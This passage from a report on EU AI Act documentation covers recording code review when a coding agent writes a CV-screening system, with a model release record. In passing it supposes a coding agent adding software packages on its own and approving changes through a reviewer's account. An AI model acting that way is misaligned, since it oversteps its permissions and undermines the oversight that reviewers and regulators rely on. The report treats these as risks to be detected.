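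The provider should still use the hidden scenarios, the morning comparison and perhaps a proof, since each could catch something a reviewer misses. But an engineer can probably read the override function, and the code that interferes with it, in a day or two. Because so much depends on this fairly small amount of code, the provider would struggle to argue that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible if nobody had read it.

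## Records that show what was reviewed

An authority that investigates the CV-screening software in 2031 may want to know whether anyone read the override function before a release in 2028. By then the engineers may have left and the provider may have changed coding agents several times, so the authority would have to rely on the provider's records. The AI Act requires a lot of documentation for a high-risk system, but none of its documentation duties mentions code review. The July 2026 amendments did not change that, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

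### The technical documentation

The provider has to draw up the technical documentation under Article 11 before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists its minimum contents, and three of the items come close to code review:

- **Development methods.** The provider has to describe the methods and steps it used to develop the system including, where relevant, "tools provided by third parties" and how it used them. A coding agent is such a tool in the ordinary sense of the words, so a provider whose agent wrote the ranking function should probably name the agent and describe its role. The item covers the development process in general, though, and does not ask who read which change.
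- **Oversight measures.** The provider has to assess the human oversight measures that Article 14 requires. This item is about how recruiters understand and override rankings. An account of the company's pull request approvals does not belong here.
- **Test reports.** The file must include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A signature shows that someone took responsibility for a test result. The signer may never have opened the code.

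Another Annex IV item, which may matter more in practice, requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. The standards for Articles 8 to 15 are still unfinished. If the provider relies on engineers reading the override function to meet Article 15's requirement on faults, then code review is one of those solutions and belongs in the description. This is an inference, but it gives a stronger reason to document code review than the item on oversight does.

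The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Annex IV unchanged, but it extended the option of using a simplified form from small and medium-sized enterprises to companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission must draw up this form. It would shorten the file, but the provider would still have to show that its system complies.

Under Article 83, an authority that finds no technical documentation must order the provider to fix this within a set period, even if the software has harmed nobody. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict the product or have it withdrawn.

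### Quality management and the ten-year rule

Article 17 requires written procedures for design control, design verification, quality control and managing modifications. The provider must also specify which examinations and tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. These procedures can include a rule such as "a second engineer reads every change to the override function before merge".

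The rule describes what should happen, so the provider needs separate evidence that the reviews took place. Article 17 also requires procedures for keeping "all relevant documentation and information". A provider that has made code review part of its quality control would struggle to argue that proof of the reviews is irrelevant.

Public information about EN 18286, the quality management standard that supports Article 17, mainly covers its subject, dates and legal status. It does not establish whether a provider has to keep a record of approval for each change.

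Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documentation and a few other papers for ten years after the system goes on the market. This leaves two questions open for code review:

- **Do individual reviews count?** Article 18 doesn't list pull requests or review comments. A provider that would cite its reviews as evidence of compliance should keep them as long as the documents they support.
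- **When do the ten years start?** The text counts from when "the high-risk AI system" goes on the market, which suits a machine better than software that changes every week. If the period ran only from the first release in 2028, the provider could discard the file on a 2037 release within months. The cautious reading is to keep each release's records for ten years.

Git, the version-control system that most developers use, stores the history of the code, but hosting services such as GitHub store the approvals and review comments separately. A provider that moves its code to another hosting service could lose those records unless it exports them first.

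The change history can determine whether the high-risk rules apply. Under Article 111, a system that went on the market before the rules start is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider first sells the CV-screening software in early 2027, it will need to show which of the agent's later changes, if any, altered the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

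The coding agent's supplier holds some useful records, such as which version of the model was running on a given day. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with suppliers of tools "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system" on the information and assistance they will give, and the Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It is unclear whether a coding agent counts as such a tool, because developers use it to build the system rather than as part of it. Either way, the provider can include access to these records in its contract with the supplier.

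### Logs of the running system

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep these logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, and Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. These logs record what the running software did, not the history of its code that developers see with `git log`.

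In the CV-screening software, the log might show that a recruiter moved an applicant from rank 212 to rank 10 at 15:04, and that the nightly recalculation moved the applicant back at 02:00. These entries would expose the defect, but not that an agent wrote the recalculation code or that the engineer who approved it had looked only at the test results.

Article 12 does mention changes to the system, since it requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A log entry showing that version 4.2 started running at midnight would help with this, but it would not list the code changes in that version. A provider can connect the logs to the records of code changes and reviews by including the version number in every log entry. An investigator could then trace a wrong ranking to the code that produced it and to whoever reviewed that code.

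The two records can be connected only while both exist. If the provider deletes its logs after six months and an applicant complains in the seventh, the provider will still have years of development documents but no record of what the software did with the application.

Article 12 requires logs to identify human checkers in one case only, the people who verify biometric matches under Article 14(5).

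### AESIA's advice on documentation

A second non-binding guide from AESIA (2025) covers technical documentation. It dates from December 2025, so it quotes Article 11 as it stood before the amendments. It advises providers to write a procedure for tracking changes, put a named person in charge of it, and store the documents for ten years where nobody can lose or secretly alter them. In one of its examples, a start-up deposits the access details for its backups with a notary.

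AESIA's other advice is easier to apply to code review. For each update, it recommends a sheet with the date, the version, the reason for the change, the changes themselves, test results from before and after, and the parts of the documentation that the provider revised. In its example, two large customers of an employee promotion system want faster results. The sheet records their request, the updated software libraries, the architecture changes and the new processing time shown on the screen. A provider could also record on the sheet who or what wrote the code and who read which version of it.

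Annex IV requires only the provider's name, but AESIA suggests also describing the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system. This would help show that a reviewer was competent to judge the ranking function. AESIA also recommends listing every third-party library with its version and the date the provider added it. Comparing that list with the approved one would reveal a package the agent had added on its own.

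### What a record can prove

Three claims about a change are easy to confuse:

1. AI wrote it.
2. A person approved it.
3. A person examined it.

Each can be true without the others. An engineer may approve a change unread, or study it for an hour and leave the approval to a colleague. The usual evidence supports these claims to different degrees. (A commit is a saved set of edits in Git, and a pull request can contain several.)

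| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a commit | AI wrote at least part of the code | A developer can delete the label, or add it after accepting a single AI suggestion |
| Approval event | An account approved a particular version | An agent may have used the account, or someone may have changed the code afterwards |
| Time spent | A person had time to examine the code | The reviewer may have read the code elsewhere, or left the page open |
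| Comments | Somebody, or some AI tool, looked at part of the code | A comment may be trivial, while a careful reviewer may have nothing to add |
| Requested changes | An examination affected the outcome | The request may concern one variable name in 600 lines |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers sometimes refuse changes | The rate depends on the quality of what they receive |

A requested change is usually the best evidence that a reviewer examined the code, particularly if the request identifies a defect that the tests missed. It doesn't show that the reviewer read the rest of the code, though, and a careful reviewer has no reason to request anything if the code has no faults.

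Rejection rates are especially hard to interpret. If 5% of an agent's changes are defective and one team's reviewers catch 60% of those, they reject 3% of all changes. If 30% are defective and another team's reviewers catch only 10% of those, they also reject 3%. Yet the first team lets through 2 defective changes in every hundred, and the second lets through 27.

Targets make all these figures less reliable. If a manager rewards reviewers for approving changes within four hours, a reviewer who finds a defect will miss the target because they have to send the change back and wait for a new version, while a reviewer who overlooks the defect will meet it. Reviewers could meet a target for comments by leaving trivial ones, such as praise for variable names. A provider that wants to use review data as evidence should therefore avoid paying or ranking people by it.

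For critical code, the provider could ask the reviewer for a short note on what they checked, such as "I followed a saved position through the nightly recalculation, with a new application arriving at midnight." A reviewer who did the work can write this in a minute. An AI tool can write it even faster, so the note is useful mainly if colleagues sometimes ask the reviewer to explain it.

### Where to keep the labels

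#### Commit headers

Diomidis Spinellis, in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026), proposes adding standard headers to each commit message. The headers record the AI tool and model, a summary of the task, the prompts, and the AI's role, such as bug-fixing or code generation. They are partly meant to help engineers find the cause of a problem long after the agent wrote the code, and locate other code with the same cause. If one version of a model turns out to mishandle time zones, the provider can search for all the code that version wrote.

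The prompts are probably the most valuable part for a reviewer, who can compare the code with the original request. But if a developer pastes a real applicant's CV into a prompt, that personal data enters the permanent history of the code.

The headers support only the first of the three claims. The "code-review" role means that AI did the reviewing. Organisations may add their own headers, so the provider could record the human reviewer's name and the version that person read. Spinellis also allows developers to keep the headers in Git notes, which are attached to commits. Git does not copy notes by default when someone copies a codebase, so an archive made with the default settings would lack them.

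#### A file for the whole codebase

Korext's *AI Attestation* (2026) describes a file that summarises, for a whole codebase, how many commits involved AI and which tools developers used. A program compiles the file from commit messages, author names and dates, without reading any code. In the sample file, 438 of 1,247 commits (35.1%) involved AI.

That figure counts only detectable AI use. Korext rates a co-author line in the commit message as highly reliable evidence and a tool's settings as weak evidence, but a developer who deletes the co-author line may not be counted at all. A commit with one edited line also counts the same as a commit with 2,000.

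According to the project, the file is meant to show whether anyone has "reviewed or scanned" the AI-generated code. The sample file gives an automated scan's score of 94 and its count of findings by severity, but it doesn't identify a human reviewer. Someone who saw only "PASS" could easily mistake the scan for a human review.

#### The withdrawn Python marker

*A decorator to mark AI-assisted code*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, put the label in the code itself. Developers would place a label above each AI-generated function and set it to "reviewed" once a person had checked the function. Programming tools would warn anyone who used an unreviewed function, and a report could show how much of the AI-generated code people had reviewed. In the proposal's example, they had reviewed 2,189 of 3,421 lines, or 64%.

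The author withdrew the proposal after other developers raised several objections:

- "Reviewed" could mean anything from a glance to a full security check.
- A review applies to one version of a function, but the marker would stay in place when somebody changed the function later.
- The boundary of "AI-generated" is unclear when a person accepts one suggestion or rewrites half of the code.
- A developer who merely uses a function can do little about a warning that nobody reviewed it.
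- An "unreviewed" setting assumes that teams merge unreviewed code, which a proper process should prevent.

The last objection is fair for a project that requires review of everything, but less so for a company that has chosen partial review. The second objection is the most serious for the CV-screening provider. If the agent edited the override function a week after someone reviewed it, the marker would still show the function as reviewed, even though nobody had read the new code.

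The commit history is not a sufficient audit trail for the third claim, although the author concluded that it was. As another participant had already explained, Git shows who last changed each surviving line, but that person may not be the reviewer. When a team combines several commits into one before merging, even the authorship can become unclear. The provider therefore needs the approval and the reviewer's findings as well as the commit history, and all of them should refer to the same version.

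### Should developers mark AI contributions at all?

Most developers surveyed want AI to mark its work, though support is lower than for other general guidelines. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers in 2025. A year later, they asked 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and Pfizer to rate the guidelines. One says that AI should clearly annotate its contributions to distinguish them from human work. Of those with an opinion, 95% found it relevant to their work and 81% wanted to adopt it. At least 92% wanted to adopt each of the other five guidelines that apply to all kinds of work.

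Supporters suggested labelling AI-written review comments, crediting AI as a co-author, and marking content as both AI-generated and human-reviewed. One said that knowing AI wrote the code was critical to reviewing it effectively. Opponents worried that developers who can point to a label may feel less responsible for the code ("not my fault, AI wrote that!"). One opponent labels their own contributions instead, assuming that AI generates about 90% of what people do. Developers with more AI experience were less willing to adopt the guideline, at 78% compared with 86%.

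The second objection has some force in a company where an agent writes nearly all the code, since a label on nine changes out of ten hardly helps a reviewer choose what to read. Recording the model's name and version would still help with tracing faults. The worry about responsibility is a reason to name a responsible person next to the AI label, and doesn't require leaving the label out.

#### The incentive to hide AI use

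In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers said they treat AI-written code more strictly. A developer with a deadline therefore has a reason not to label code as AI-written, and colleagues may never notice.

Hidden AI use distorts reported review coverage. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes and developers label 70 of them. Reviewers read 63 of the labelled changes and 12 of the others. The provider would report coverage of 90% (63 of 70), but the true figure is 75% (75 of 100). The unlabelled changes would also miss any extra checks reserved for AI-written code.

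Developers can save time by hiding an agent's role, because disclosure brings extra scrutiny. Defenders of disclosure argue that this scrutiny is not a sign of distrust, because reviewers have always wanted to know when code came from somewhere else. They may be right, but two changes to the process would help more. The provider can have the agent commit under its own account, so that labelling doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. It can also base the level of review on what a change affects, whoever wrote it. A change to the stop button would then get two reviewers with or without a label, so hiding the agent's role would save no time.

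### A model record for a partly reviewed release

Suppose the provider releases version 4.2 of the CV-screening software on 12 May 2028. Nobody reads the agent's changes to the logging function, under the exemption that the provider has already justified in writing. The record of the release could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | All 500 changes that the coding agent made between 6 March and 12 May 2028. People wrote another 31 changes, which this record does not cover. |
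| Unit | One merged change. We also give the number of lines added or removed. |
| Coverage | People reviewed 145 changes (29%), or 12,400 of 40,000 lines (31%), all before merge. Nobody reviewed 347. For the other 8, which we merged during an outage on 3 April, we have no record either way. |
| Selection method | We reviewed all 60 changes that could affect the ranking, the explanations or recruiters' control over the system ("critical changes"). Of the 425 others outside the logging function, we reviewed a random 85. We reviewed none of the 15 changes to the logging function. |
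| Reviewers | Four engineers, none of whom had prompted the agent for the change they reviewed. First readings took about 80 hours. A second engineer read the 22 changes to the override function, stop button and rejection letters. The attached list gives names, qualifications and the version each person read. |
| Findings | Reviewers sent back 9 critical changes, 6 of them for defects. In one, an override lapsed when another applicant withdrew. Three of the 85 sampled changes had defects, all in help texts. The agent corrected all nine defects, and the reviewers read the new versions. |
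| Unreviewed remainder | 340 general changes, including the 8 without a record, and 15 logging changes. We estimate that the 340 contain about 20 defects, with a plausible range of 4 to 56. |
| Substitutes | Tests based on our contracts, static analysis and another company's AI reviewer checked all 500 changes. A separate program compares the log with the database every hour. |
| Sign-off | The head of product safety, who could have delayed the release, accepted the remaining risk on 12 May 2028. |

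The estimate of 20 defects comes from the random sample. Reviewers found defects in 3 of 85 changes, or 3.5%. They had caught 60% of planted defects in an earlier exercise, so dividing 3.5% by 0.6 gives about 5.9%, or 20 of the 340 changes. The range reflects the small sample and would be wider if it also allowed for uncertainty about the 60%.

The 29% coverage includes every change that the provider identified as critical. The reviewers' pace of about 155 lines an hour is plausible because it is below the threshold of 200 that McIntosh and colleagues used.

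The weakest part is how the provider identified the critical changes. None of the 85 sampled changes was critical, but with a sample of that size, the error rate could still be up to about 3.5%. As many as 12 of the 340 unread changes could therefore affect the ranking or the override function. The provider should also run an automated search for unread edits to any code that the critical functions use.

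The AI Act does not prescribe this record. The provider could put its selection rule in the quality management documentation and a summary of the results in the technical documentation. The attached list is useful evidence, but it is also personal data about employees, which is a good reason not to keep every reviewer's minute-by-minute activity for ten years.

### The risk of overstating review

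It would be tempting to replace the whole table with "our engineers review all AI-generated code". For version 4.2 this would be false. More careful statements can mislead too:

- "A person approved every change" may be true, but a reader will probably understand it to mean that a person examined every change.
- "We reviewed 90% of changes" may be accurate even if people skipped the longest changes and read only a small share of the lines.
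- "We know of no unreviewed changes" could mean that the provider keeps no records.

Under Article 21, an authority can request the information and documents it needs to check a system's conformity. Article 99(5) allows fines for companies that answer such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the European Parliament and Council extended this rule to companies slightly above that size. A small provider with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €400,000, while a large one with €2 billion could face up to €20 million.

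A provider could be fined under Article 99(5) for what it told the authority about reviewing an override function, even if the function itself works well. An exaggerated claim on the company's website doesn't fall under Article 99(5), because it isn't a reply to a request, though it may create liability under contract or consumer law. If the same claim is in the technical documentation, the provider repeats it to the authority whenever it hands over the file, so a careless summary that an engineer wrote in 2028 could count as misleading information if the authority requests the file in 2033.

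National authorities will supervise most providers. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office supervises companies that develop both a general-purpose AI model and the system based on it, which could include a large AI company that sold CV-screening software built on its own model. The AI Office can order a company to retain documents. During an inspection, it can also copy records, ask staff to explain facts or documents, and record their answers, so an engineer whose name is on an approval might have to explain what they checked.

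A provider that discovers a mistake in its records should correct them openly and keep the original version. If it finds in June that nobody had read two of the 60 critical changes in version 4.2, it should have someone read them at once and record that the review took place in June, after the release. Backdating the approvals would make the review look complete, but it would replace an explainable error with a false statement the provider could not defend.
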